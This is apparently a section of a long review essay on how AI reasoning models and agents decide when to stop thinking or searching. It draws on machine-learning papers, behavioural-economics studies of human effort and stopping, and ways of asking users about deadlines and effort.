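A language model stops thinking when it produces a marker that ends its reasoning, rather than by solving an explicit equation, and its training determines when that tends to happen. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore built the value of computation into the training reward. For each question, a model wrote four chains of reasoning. Each chain's reward was the amount by which it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to its length. They trained the model on the chains with above-average rewards and repeated the process for five rounds. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote 146 tokens per question with 63.5% accuracy, compared with 215 tokens and 61.9% accuracy under a similar method that rewarded only correct answers.

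Those models are now old, and the benchmarks were easy. The more lasting limitation is that training fixes the penalty for length, so the model reasons more briefly for everyone, including a shopper who has a free weekend and wants it to take its time.

By 2026, reasoning models were writing thousands of tokens per question, and they often kept writing after they had found the answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reached the correct answer within 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. More than half of the correct responses from the three models examined in the paper contained steps after the answer.

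They looked for a stopping signal in the model's probabilities. Ordinary sampling builds one chain by drawing each token at random according to its probability. Their search extends several chains at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability so far. In these chains, once the search was wide enough, the end-of-thinking marker ranked first among the candidates the first time it appeared. On 100 mathematics problems, the search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its thinking from 3,126 tokens to 2,213.

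Running a search for every question takes a lot of compute, so they also used it in training, where it supplied two of the eight attempts at each problem. On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model then needed 2,141 tokens instead of 3,871, and its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. Accuracy didn't always improve, though. Another model, Qwen3-8B, used 45% fewer tokens on a set of competition problems but scored 66.6% instead of 67.3%.

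"Implicitly know" somewhat overstates a signal that shows up reliably only after a search has found the right chain. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version that needs no search or training. It ends the reasoning when the marker ranks high enough among the candidates for the next token, for example in the top five, and saves over 30% of tokens on average. Both methods look for the point after which more reasoning no longer helps, and stopping there suits nearly everyone. But whether to stop earlier for the laptop user, while further work would still help, depends on what her time is worth.

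*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) makes that trade-off adjustable. Its system, StreamStop, adds a small model that reads an agent's reasoning as it appears and decides every 16 tokens whether the agent should act. To train this model, Oh and Lee recorded what the agent would have done if cut off at each point and whether that matched its action after full reasoning. Stopping at point t earns γ^t if the actions match and nothing if they don't, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, another 16 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a match by about 1% of its current level. An operator can change γ without retraining.

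In a simulated online shop, one of StreamStop's test environments, an agent with full reasoning completed 43.0% of purchases correctly and used 5,945 reasoning tokens for each. At γ = 0.99 it completed 42.8% with 3,464 tokens, and at 0.98 it completed 40.3% with 2,675. In a simulated science laboratory, the same agent's success rate fell more, from 52.1% to 49.2% at γ = 0.99, though it used less than half the tokens. One weakness is that StreamStop targets the action the agent would eventually take, right or wrong, and in the shop full reasoning led to the wrong purchase more often than not. StreamStop also controls only how long the agent thinks before each click, so it can't decide that the agent has compared enough laptops.

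### Agents that plan their own work

An assistant needs probabilities to decide whether to search again, but a language model's stated confidence is often unreliable. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) corrects this confidence before giving it to the agent. On one set of factual questions, a correction fitted to past answers reduced the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.

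If searching multiplies the value of a correct answer by γ, the agent should search when γ times its accuracy after searching is at least its accuracy without searching. With γ = 0.9 and 80% accuracy after searching, it should search whenever it is less than 72% sure. In an artificial task of finding a prize in one of several boxes, even a small reasoning model could follow the best policy once it had the probabilities. Realistic tasks are harder. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), telling agents the rule or the penalty for searching did not make them base their decision to stop on the evidence.

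A more elaborate design gives the stopping decision to a separate controller. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Meta to direct other model calls, the workers. The controller repeats four stages: it assesses what the workers have found, proposes what to do next, evaluates which proposal is worth spending part of the remaining budget on, and then either sends out instructions or stops and submits an answer. The model makes this evaluation in words and does not try to calculate a value of computation. For comparison, they built an agent with the same workers that chose each action in a single call.

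On a test that requires agents to reconstruct whole programs, the controller passed 71.5% of the hidden checks and the simpler agent passed 63.7%, both using GPT-5.5 with a limit of 1,200 calls. Much of the difference seems to come from the simpler agent stopping early. It used only about 18% of its calls, which looks like the result of one-step reasoning, though the experiment can't confirm that cause. Making more calls wasn't enough by itself. With another model, Opus 4.8, the simpler agent doubled its calls as the limit rose from 400 to 1,200, but its score increased only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

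The controller's own calls count towards the limit, so the regress has a measurable downside. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the controller scored 56.6%, six points below the simpler agent. It overtook the simpler agent only at larger budgets, reaching 67.2% at 1,200 calls. On chess problems it did worse than the simpler agent, apparently because extra checking sometimes led the model to abandon a correct answer. In theory, this can't happen to an ideal reasoner, which can ignore a useless check.

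Dividing effort among several questions, the newspaper company's problem, is even harder for models without such a controller. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams in which all questions shared one token budget and each question showed its point value. The models mostly worked through the exam in order, rather than favouring questions worth many points for little work, as a strategic solver would. With 20 questions, the number of tokens a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it towards the valuable questions.

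*$R^3$-Bench* (2026) found something similar with six problems per budget. At the looser of its two budgets, giving each problem an equal share would have beaten the allocation chosen by four of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains models for the task, using sets of three problems with a shared limit. When a user asks several questions at once and says which one matters most, a model without this training may give more weight to their order than to what she said.

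### Whose costs the calculation counts

Most of these systems minimise something other than the user's waiting time. De Sabbata and colleagues penalise reasoning tokens, as do Oh and Lee. Hammar and colleagues penalise the dollars spent on each round, and Dahal and colleagues penalise model calls. Wei and colleagues cite both the user's waiting time and the provider's costs as reasons to shorten reasoning, but they measure tokens.

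Fewer tokens usually mean a shorter wait, but this can fail to hold when a system runs slow web searches or works in parallel. To reduce calls, a system might run ten jobs one after another so that it can stop early, and keep the user waiting several times as long as if it had run them all at once.

The size of the charge matters as much as the unit. Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second, so that StreamStop's 16-token interval lasts a fifth of a second. At γ = 0.99, an answer then loses about 40% of its value in ten seconds. On the laptop user's $140 decision, that would be a loss of $55, but at $1 a minute, ten seconds of her time is worth only 17 cents. To reflect her time alone, γ would have to be about 0.99998, and almost any useful reasoning would then be worth the wait. Settings like 0.99 may be sensible for a company that pays for the computing, but they penalize delay far too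 heavily for her.

Hammar and colleagues let the operator set the value of a good answer. They set it to 0.01, which makes a perfect program worth one cent. A single round with the most expensive of their three models also costs one cent, so stopping almost immediately is correct. A programmer who planned to use the code for years would presumably choose a much higher number. The calculation is the same either way, and whoever enters the value decides whose interests it serves.

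Even a designer who wanted to count the user's time against each step would have to estimate that time in advance. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses a rough proxy for a step's running time and token use, because the actual amounts may be known only afterward. The laptop example avoids this problem by assuming that every check takes exactly ten minutes. If a check might take two minutes or forty, the assistant also needs to average over those possibilities, and a user with a deadline will care most about the forty-minute case.

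*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) does account for the attention that questions take from a person, by penalizing each question. Its agent is missing one requirement for a task and can either search for it or ask someone who isn't always available. The best policy depends only on how many searches have failed. If the penalty is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits for a reply. If the penalty is very large, the agent should keep searching past the point where it would have stopped if a question were already pending, because finding the answer itself would still spare the person the interruption.

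## How people decide when to stop, and when to follow their wishes

Any calculation of when to stop needs a value for the user's time. The user has to supply that value, either in words or through her behaviour, and she may misjudge how much investigation she wants. Psychologists and economists have measured how much people will give up to avoid thinking, and how close people's decisions about when to stop come to the best rule. Most of these experiments concern people's own thinking, so the results apply only partly to someone waiting for a machine.

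### What people pay to avoid thinking

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, put a price on mental effort by offering people money to think harder. They used the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back is easy, but the 4-back requires holding four letters in mind and updating them every few seconds.

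After practising, participants chose which levels to repeat for pay. A first choice might be between $2 for the 4-back and $1 for the 1-back. The offer for the easier task went up if they picked the harder one and down if they picked the easier one. Each adjustment was half as large as the one before. After six choices, the offer was within about two cents of the amount at which the participant found the two tasks equally attractive. Researchers call this method *effort discounting* because it measures how much of a reward's value the effort takes away.

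Twenty-five adults aged 18 to 30 found doing the 4-back for $2 as attractive, on average, as doing the 1-back for 98 cents, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Twenty-five adults aged 63 to 88 would give up an average of $1.60. Individuals differed even more than the age groups did, with some always choosing the harder task and others nearly always choosing the easier one.

Every level took the same time, and pay depended on keeping up the effort rather than on answering correctly, so the price people charged seems to reflect the effort itself. People who said they enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition, tended to charge less, but the trait explained only about 10% of the variation in price. An assistant therefore couldn't learn much from a personality questionnaire about how much a user would charge for mental effort.

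The wage people want for mental work also depends on the kind of work. Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024), in *Wagers for work*, asked 100 people to name a fair wage for each round of a memory task. A computer then drew a random offer. If the offer was above the named wage, the participant did the task and received the offer. Otherwise, they did an easier task for less. Under these rules, participants did best by naming the lowest wage they would accept, since asking for more meant missing good offers and asking for less meant working for less than the effort was worth. The average wage was 2.8 points for the 2-back but 2.4 for another task that required remembering two items but had no misleading near-matches. People seemed to mind taking in new information and ignoring distractions more than holding extra items in memory. By the same logic, a short report full of conflicting findings might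 tire a user more than a long, orderly one, though this experiment didn't test reports.

Avoiding effort can feel like a reward. In two experiments in *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* (Gheza, Kool and Pourtois, 2023), participants picked one of four doors and won a few cents half the time. When they didn't win, they had to do arithmetic to earn the money, and they knew in advance whether it would be easy or hard. They enjoyed winning more when it spared them hard arithmetic than when it spared them easy arithmetic. An earlier version of the experiment had compared effort with no effort, so participants might just have been glad to save time. In these two experiments, the easy and hard problems appeared on the same schedule.

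### Too long on close calls

Someone with many decisions to make should spend the most time where thinking improves the outcome the most. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, found that people spent too long on choices between options of nearly equal value, even when incentives favoured spending that time elsewhere. Cutting people off when a decision took too long improved how they divided their time. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, found that people wasted time in the same way and that a simple intervention made them better off.

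The laptops show why deliberating over a close call can be a bad use of time. If the assistant has no idea which laptop is better, a check cuts the risk of buying the wrong one from 50% to 20%. That is worth $60 if the better laptop is worth $200 more than the other, but only $6 if it is worth $20 more. The choice feels equally hard in both cases, but in the second the check is worth less than the $10 it costs a user who loses $1 a minute.

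Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) interpret slow decisions more favourably in *The allocation of time in decision-making*. They timed people making 27 choices between rewards at different dates. A model in which people allocate their time optimally, and so decide faster when one option is clearly better, explained 54% of the variance in average decision time. Spending longer on close options is reasonable, because someone who can't tell which is better doesn't yet know whether the difference is small or large.

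However, the longer she hesitates, the smaller the difference is likely to be, because she would probably have noticed a large one sooner. The value of continuing therefore tends to fall. Chabris and colleagues show that decision times have the pattern that good time management would produce, but people could follow that pattern and still take too long over every close call. The cut-off is better evidence of whether people take too long, because interrupting people who were already dividing their time well should have made their results worse.

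### Buying information and waiting for it

People also misjudge how much information to collect. In an experiment by Descamps, Massoni and Page (*Learning to hesitate*, 2021), participants could choose immediately or collect more information first. They collected too much when they needed little and too little when they needed a lot.

Descamps and colleagues explain this pattern by random errors in comparing the options. If the best decision is to stop immediately, an error can only lead people to gather too much information. If the best decision is to continue for ten rounds, people have a chance to stop by mistake in each round. With a 5% chance of such an error per round, 40% of people would stop too early. Telling everyone to search less would therefore help with simple questions but do harm on difficult ones. Participants tended to approach the best strategy with practice, but only when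 information was relatively expensive.

The experiments most similar to waiting for an assistant are in Linda McCaughey's doctoral thesis, *Information Costs in Sample-Based Decisions* (2023). Arrows pointing up or down appeared one at a time, and participants used them to judge how likely an option was to succeed. The session had a fixed length, so waiting for more arrows left less time for later decisions. Participants waited far too long, and this did not improve over four experiments designed to help them. They waited longer when a wrong answer lost them three points and less when it lost them nothing, so they understood which way to adjust, but their waits were much too long to begin with.

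McCaughey and her co-authors then had some participants compete against a fast virtual rival, which made the decision and took the points whenever it was ready first. Participants sped up while the rival was there. Once it was gone, they waited only slightly less than people who had never faced it, and they still believed a moderate pace was more efficient than a fast one.

When participants spent points instead of time on each arrow, they no longer tended to collect too many overall. They bought too many at some prices and too few at others, much as in the experiment by Descamps and colleagues. McCaughey attributes the difference to people seeing the price of an arrow but not what they lose by waiting. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, but they did not see the decisions they no longer had time to make. Users of an assistant may have the same problem, since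 they can see whether the answer is good but not what else they would have done with the time.

### Evidence from chess

Chess programs are now strong enough to grade every human move, which makes chess a useful test outside the laboratory. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games. For each additional minute players spent on a move, they were 2.3 percentage points less likely to play the move the program rated best. The difference was still 1.6 points after the researchers accounted for the position's complexity, the gap between the two best moves and the time left on the clock.

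Slow moves can be worse on average even if every minute of thought helps, because players answer quickly when they see a good move at once and think longest when they are unsure. Howard (2021), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used the different time limits of online games to separate cause from correlation and found that more time leads to better moves. Similarly, if an assistant's longest investigations produce its worst answers, developers should be cautious about concluding that shorter investigations would produce better ones.

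Chess players also seem to think longer when thinking is more useful. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied over 12 million online games. To estimate how much thinking helps in a position, they compared the move a chess program picks after a very shallow search with the one it picks after a deep search. Players spent more time on positions where the deeper search found a better move, and this relationship was stronger among more skilled players.

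Howard also tested whether players spent the right amount of time on each move. He compared how much a little more thought improves the current move with how much the lost time hurts their play later in the game. For strong players, he found no difference between the two. Weaker players spent too long on their moves when they had little time left. When a player's time is running low, the website beeps and changes the colour of the clock. This made players move faster, especially weaker ones. Their mistakes became somewhat larger, but Howard argues that they were using their time better, because each second had become so valuable.

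Chess players are unusually well placed to learn when to stop deliberating. They make the same kind of decision thousands of times, they watch the clock run down, and they soon find out whether they have lost. Someone who buys a laptop every five years gets very little of this practice.

### Expecting to need more information

In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) report seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. They found that people generally expect to use more information to make a decision than they actually do.

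In the first study, participants saw a collage of 40 similar paintings and then one of them at full size. Some predicted how many they would need to see before deciding whether they liked the style, and their average prediction was about 16. Others looked at the paintings one by one and made up their minds after about 3.5. They knew they would have to view all 40 anyway, so deciding sooner wouldn't let them finish early.

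The same thing happened when participants judged other people. They expected to see 5.25 bad acts on average before concluding that someone was, for example, a bad neighbour, but reached that verdict after 3.46. Business students were asked to write exactly as many short essays for a job application as a hiring manager would need. They wrote an average of 3.81, but the managers made up their minds after 2.09.

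The gap was much smaller when Klein and O'Brien compared people's predictions with their own later behaviour. One day into a five-day trial of an email service, participants who were still undecided expected to make up their minds after 3.4 days, and did so after 3.0.

These results show that people's predictions differ from their behaviour, but most don't show which is mistaken. Someone who knows after four paintings that she likes the style may have nothing more to learn, while a manager who stops after two essays may be missing something in the third. Only one study had an objective standard. Participants guessed the winners of Senate elections from photographs of the candidates, and could give up part of their winnings to look for longer than a second. About 60% did, without becoming more accurate, and participants with this option ended up with $1.26 on average instead of nearly $1.50.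 But the experimenters had deliberately picked elections in which a first impression is a good guide.

O'Brien says in Chicago Booth's *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize* that people find it hard to know in advance which questions need a lot of information. The one recorded replication of Klein and O'Brien's work, published by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, succeeded. That is modestly reassuring, since only 14 of the 26 replications in the same project found a significant effect in the original direction. Klein and O'Brien didn't test high-stakes situations, where they expect people would collect more information.

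### Thinking for oneself and waiting for a machine

A person's own thinking takes time and effort. An assistant's thinking takes time and often money, but it doesn't tire the user, who can do something else in the meantime. The prices that Westbrook and colleagues found therefore don't apply to the assistant's work. They may well apply to what the user must do herself, such as answering the assistant's questions and reading its report.

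This makes a user's own habits a poor guide to what she wants from an assistant. Someone who hates comparing laptops will probably do it quickly and badly. An assistant might infer that she wants a quick answer, when she would be glad for it to spend an hour on the work she dislikes. Someone who enjoys the comparison might want the assistant to leave more of it to her. Both cases are guesses, because none of these experiments let people delegate the thinking.

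McCaughey's findings seem more likely to carry over, since her participants mostly waited for information to appear. But they had to keep watching, and because the session length was fixed, every second they waited clearly left less time for the rest of it. A user who goes for lunch while the assistant works may lose almost nothing by waiting. The chess lesson about slow decisions and hard problems is statistical, so it also applies to machines. The exact amounts by which people misjudged their needs in tasks with paintings and arrows almost certainly don't apply to a twenty-minute investigation. Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, note that little evidence exists even on how people trade speed against accuracy in their own more deliberate economic decisions.

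What people say about waiting may also differ from how they experience it. In *Experience Matters*, a study of impatience, people's answers to a questionnaire about hypothetical delays did not correlate with their choices in tasks with real ones. One suggested reason is that people underestimate how unpleasant a 30-second wait can be. But the questionnaire covered much longer delays, so the mismatch may partly reflect the difference between seconds and months. If this explanation is right, a user who sincerely says she doesn't mind waiting may be wrong.

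### When a wish looks mistaken

Suppose the laptop assistant has made one check and is 90% confident in A. The user tells it to continue until it is at least 95% sure. If her time is worth $1 a minute, this looks like a mistake. Reaching 95% would take about 19 minutes on average and reduce her expected loss from a wrong purchase by about $14, so she would be about $5 worse off. The assistant could obey her, explain the cost and then obey, or stop anyway.

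The best argument for obeying her is that the assistant may be wrong about what her time is worth. If she is at home and loses only 20 cents a minute, continuing makes her about $10 better off, and overruling a sensible wish would cost her twice as much as obeying a mistaken one. On these numbers, the assistant should overrule her only if it is at least two-thirds sure that her time is worth the higher amount. She may also have reasons that the calculation omits, such as having to justify the purchase to her business partner. And a provider that pays for the computing saves money whenever its assistant decides that a user has asked for too much. Zhu (2025) observes in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* that companies as well as policymakers increasingly use findings about the brain to justify paternalism.

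But if the assistant obeys without comment, the user decides without information it could have given her. The assistant can estimate that continuing will take about 19 minutes and has roughly a one in thirteen chance of changing the recommendation. The user can't easily work this out, but she knows better than the assistant what 19 minutes are worth to her. Telling her the estimate and then doing what she says uses both kinds of knowledge and leaves the decision with her.

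The evidence that information helps is mixed. The low-time warning improved how chess players used their clocks, but McCaughey's participants hardly benefited from feedback, even when it was simplified. Klein and O'Brien add that trying to convince people that a general psychological effect applies to them has had mixed results. A specific warning at the moment of decision, like the beep, seems more promising than a general reminder that people often search for too long. But reading a warning and reconsidering takes effort, and for an answer that arrives in 45 seconds, that effort could easily outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake.

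People who favour correction can reply that people make some mistakes even when they have good information, and that Oud's cut-off helped where incentives had failed. A cut-off is also fairly safe when the options are close in value. If two laptops differ in value by $20, stopping too early can't cost the user more than $20. The opposite correction, a forced delay, may help people who decide too quickly. *Pause before action* cites experiments in which short pauses led people to choose gambles with higher expected value more often and to share less misinformation. A milder correction is a nudge, which makes one option easier without removing the others. The assistant could, for example, recommend A at 90% confidence and continue only if the user asks again.

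It is hard to know which correction a person needs. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the rewards and can calculate the best stopping point. An assistant has to estimate how much the user cares about, say, battery life, and a choice that looks close to the assistant may be easy for the user. Since some people search too long and others stop too soon, a cut-off meant for the first group will also stop some who haven't searched enough. The experiments also interrupted people's own thinking, and no one has tested whether users do better when an assistant ends its work against their instructions.

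For ordinary decisions, the best-supported approach is to warn the user briefly, when the stakes justify it, and then do what she asks. A nudge is defensible if she can easily reverse it. A cut-off that she can't override would need much better evidence than this. But these arguments assume that the user bears the consequences of a mistake and can recover from it.

### Irreversible harm and harm to others

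If the laptop user can return the wrong machine for a $30 fee, a bad choice costs her $30 instead of $200. The first check is then worth only $3, so the assistant does her little harm by following her wish for a quick answer. Following the same wish is much more dangerous if she asks whether two medicines are safe together, or tells the assistant to delete what may be the only copy of her files. She can't undo a bad result in those cases, and she may not get the chance to learn from it.

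The case for overriding a user for her own good is strongest when an action is irreversible and she doesn't understand the danger. If she would have agreed to one more minute of checking had she understood it, she has good reason to be glad of a delay. But adults make irreversible decisions all the time, and many would resent an assistant that insisted on more research before they could resign from a job. A partial solution is to separate the investigation from the action. The assistant can stop investigating when she tells it to, say what it hasn't checked, and still ask for explicit confirmation before it deletes anything.

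Delay can cause irreversible harm too. For the motorcyclist who might have been bleeding inside the skull, waiting was the dangerous mistake. An assistant that always deliberated longer when the stakes were high would be wrong when speed matters most.

Harm to other people raises a different problem, because the user's wish reflects only her own costs. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a quick verdict on a prospective tenant, and a wrongful rejection would cost her $20 and the applicant $500. A ten-minute check that lowers the risk of wrongful rejection by ten percentage points is worth $2 to the landlord and $50 to the applicant. If the landlord's time is worth $1 a minute, the check costs her $10, so she will decline it even though its total benefit is $52. Informing her may not change her decision, because she may already understand all of this.

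Respect for the user's choices is a weak reason to obey here, because the applicant never agreed to the shortcut. Klein and O'Brien's results add to the worry, because their participants condemned others on less evidence than they had expected to need. A minimum amount of checking that the user can't waive is therefore easier to defend when a mistake would harm someone else.

This minimum has to be limited, because many requests affect other people in some way, and an assistant that investigated every email before helping to send it would be useless. The minimum should depend on how serious the harm could be and whether anyone will catch the error later. A rejected applicant who can see the reasons and appeal has some protection against a hasty verdict. If she has no such protection, the assistant can still keep to the landlord's ten-minute limit by sharing what it has found, listing what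 it hasn't verified, and declining to give a verdict.

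## Asking users and choosing defaults

An assistant can ask a user how much deliberation she wants, but answering takes time and attention, which may be what she hoped to save. If it doesn't ask, it has to rely on a *default* (the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing) or on software that chooses for her.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the laptop assistant estimates that delay is equally likely to cost the user $1 or $3 a minute. The first ten-minute check, worth $20, leaves her $10 better off at the lower rate and $10 worse off at the higher one. On average she gains nothing, so the assistant might as well skip the check.

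If the assistant knew her rate, it would make the check only if the rate were $1 a minute. She would gain $10 half the time and lose nothing the other half, so knowing the rate is worth $5 on average. The value is still about $5 if the assistant can also make follow-up checks.

Each minute she spends on a question costs her $2 on average. A one-minute question therefore leaves her $3 better off, while a three-minute question costs $6 and leaves her $1 worse off. She breaks even at two and a half minutes.

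A question is useful only if some answer would change what the assistant does. If she lost either $1 or $1.50 a minute, the check would be worth making in both cases, so asking which would waste time. Asking is also a poor idea when the assistant can already guess the answer. If it were 90% sure that she loses $1 a minute, knowing for certain would be worth $1, but a one-minute question would cost $1.20.

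The assistant can save time by asking the question while the first check runs. If she replies after a minute that her time is worth $3 a minute, the assistant stops; if she says $1, it continues with a minute of work already done. This raises the average gain from $3 to $3.50, and even the three-minute question now yields a gain of 50 cents. But these figures assume that answering a question is no worse than waiting. People will pay to avoid mental effort, so a question that requires thought is probably more of a burden than its length suggests.

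### What to ask

Most users would struggle to say what a minute of their time is worth. They can more easily answer questions about their situation, and the assistant can estimate the rest. Four things are especially useful to know: the deadline, what an error would cost, how much effort to spend, and whether to check in along the way. The wording matters a lot:

| Topic | Hard to act on | Easier to act on |
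|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "How urgent is this?" | "Is there a time after which an answer would be no use to you?" |
| Cost of an error | "How important is accuracy?" | "Could you return the laptop if it turned out to be the wrong one?" |
| Effort | "How thorough should I be?" | "I'm 70% sure it's A. Ten more minutes would cut the risk of a wrong choice from 30% to 20%. Should I continue?" |
| Checking in | "Do you want to stay in the loop?" | "If the next check points to B, should I keep going or ask you first?" |

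Asking users how important accuracy is or how urgent a task is may not help much, because almost anyone would say that accuracy is important, and "very urgent" could mean in five minutes or by Friday. Users asked how thorough to be may also request too much, because people tend to expect to need more information than they end up using. Better questions ask for a fact, or offer a choice and state the trade-off. They also avoid pushing the user towards one answer, as "Should I check properly or just guess?" would.

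An assistant should rarely ask all four questions. It should usually ask about the deadline first, because the answer can make the others unnecessary. If the shop closes in five minutes, there is no time for a ten-minute check, so the assistant doesn't need to ask how thorough the user wants it to be.

Another approach is to show the user a plan and let her correct it. Since February 2026, people using deep research in ChatGPT have been able to edit the research plan before work begins and change direction during the run, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Correcting a plan is often easier than describing one from scratch. But reading the plan takes time, and the user may not be able to tell from a list of things to look up when the work will end.

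### Users who don't know yet

These questions assume that the user already has a preference. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that people often form one only when someone helps them understand the options. They gave 25 participants a simulated shopping task with questions about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer immediately or ask for examples or a technical explanation.

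Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference after 85% of requests for examples and 75% of requests for an explanation. Any written answer counted as a preference, so these figures don't show that the preferences were stable or led to better purchases.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who start out knowing only some of what they want. An agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the shopper then picks one based on the preferences they have formed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% accuracy when it received the full preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper discover them, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. Tests that assume users already know everything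 they want miss this problem and reward agents for asking too many questions.

Preferences about deliberation probably vary in the same way. A user can usually state a deadline when asked. She may not know whether she wants more research until she has seen a first recommendation, so it is better to ask her then. And she can't say how bad an error would be if she doesn't know what could go wrong. For example, someone asking whether two medicines are safe together needs to hear about the possible reaction before she can sensibly choose a quick answer.

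### Answers worth keeping

A question that isn't worth asking for one task may be worth asking if the assistant can reuse the answer. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller's seat preference. Asking about it lowers utility by 0.15, and knowing it raises the utility of each flight booking by 0.05. Over four bookings, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the loss from asking, but an agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask.

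Asking is generally worthwhile if the gain per task, multiplied by the expected number of later tasks that use the answer, is greater than the cost of asking. The three-minute laptop question costs $6 and saves $5 per purchase, so it pays off by the second purchase if the user's rate stays the same.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that applies this rule. It lists the user's unknown preferences and calculates how much knowing each one would improve its choices on sample tasks. It multiplies that improvement by how often it expects such tasks, then subtracts the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something private. They tested it on simulated users across 20 tasks. Of the unknown preferences worth asking about, 34.4% were worth it only because the answers would also help with later tasks. The agent learned 80.3% of these, compared with 5.1% for an agent that valued each question only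 by its benefit to the current task. Asking about everything did worse than never asking, and so did asking about whatever a language model rated most worth knowing.

Seat preferences and hotel budgets are fairly stable, but how much a delay matters can change within a day. The same user may be in a shop at closing time on Friday and at home with nothing to do on Saturday. An assistant should store standing wishes, such as "ask me before spending more than $20", and ask about deadlines each time. Reusing Friday's answer on Saturday could be worse than having no answer, because the assistant would skip a check it might otherwise have offered.

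### Adapting without asking

An assistant might also learn a user's lasting preferences from earlier conversations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PrefIx* with 14 kinds of preference about how an agent works with its user, each with two or three settings, for a total of 31 settings. For example, a user may want to confirm every action, a group of actions at once, or none. Users also differ in how they want the agent to ask questions, with some preferring them all together and others one at a time.

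A language model played the users. Each simulated user had one setting and, without stating it, had to show it through behaviour, such as getting impatient when the agent asked for confirmation. In one condition, the agents received an earlier conversation and instructions to infer the user's preferences from it. In the other, they received only general instructions. Four models served as agents and also rated the conversations on a five-point scale.

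When agents had the earlier conversation, the average score for matching the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88, a gain of 18.5%. Overall ratings of the interaction rose by 7.6%. The gain in matching preferences ranged from 4.1% for Kimi K2 to 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Agents generally adapted best to preferences about transparency, such as whether to explain their choice of tools. They did less well on preferences about how much initiative to take and how to handle failures, which relate more closely to who may extend the work.

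Besides the difference in the earlier conversation, the adapting agents were told that unnecessary interaction would count against them, which could have improved their scores by itself. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their ratings correlated reasonably well with the models' ratings (0.52 to 0.78, depending on the quality being rated). But judging someone else's simulated conversation is different from having an agent respect or ignore your own wishes.

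*PrefIx* also covers only part of a deliberation preference. It has detailed settings for confirmation and initiative, but none for how long an agent may work, how much it may spend or how sure it should be before it stops.

### Who sets the effort

The user, the model, or a *router* can set the reasoning effort for a request. A router is software that reads each request and chooses a model or effort level for it. The user knows what is at stake and how long she can wait, but often can't tell how hard the question is. A model or router may be better at estimating difficulty but has little information about her situation unless she describes it. The provider that runs the router also pays for the computing, so the router's design may reflect the provider's costs as well as the user's needs.

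Users don't necessarily learn from experience which setting to choose. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) describes reasoning effort as a *credence good*, an economic term for something, such as a car repair, whose value buyers can't readily judge even after using it. If a model answers correctly at high effort, the user doesn't learn whether low effort would have been enough.

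Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort levels on mathematics problems, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. Extra effort was often wasted on easy tasks. For software repairs that GPT-5.6-sol completed at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna could solve at any setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

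They then had each model read the task description and, before attempting the task, pick the lowest effort level it predicted would be enough. Overall, these choices did not consistently lower cost or raise accuracy compared with random ones. On 44 software repairs, for example, Kimi K3 succeeded 79.5% of the time with either method, and its own choices were only 3.1% cheaper.

A simple retry rule worked better. The model started at its lowest effort level and retried at the highest only if its answer failed an external test. On the command-line tasks, this rule raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate to 88.6%, from 83.0% when it always used the highest level tested, and cut its costs by 17.4%. All eight models succeeded more often on these tasks under the rule, though four cost more.

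Part of this improvement comes from having a second attempt. On a separate set of long programming tasks, two attempts at extra-high effort solved 79.9% of tasks at $6.04 per task, while starting at low effort and retrying at extra high solved 76.8% at $3.80. The rule also needs a reliable test of whether the answer is right. Programmers often have one, but the laptop assistant has no test for whether it recommended the wrong machine.

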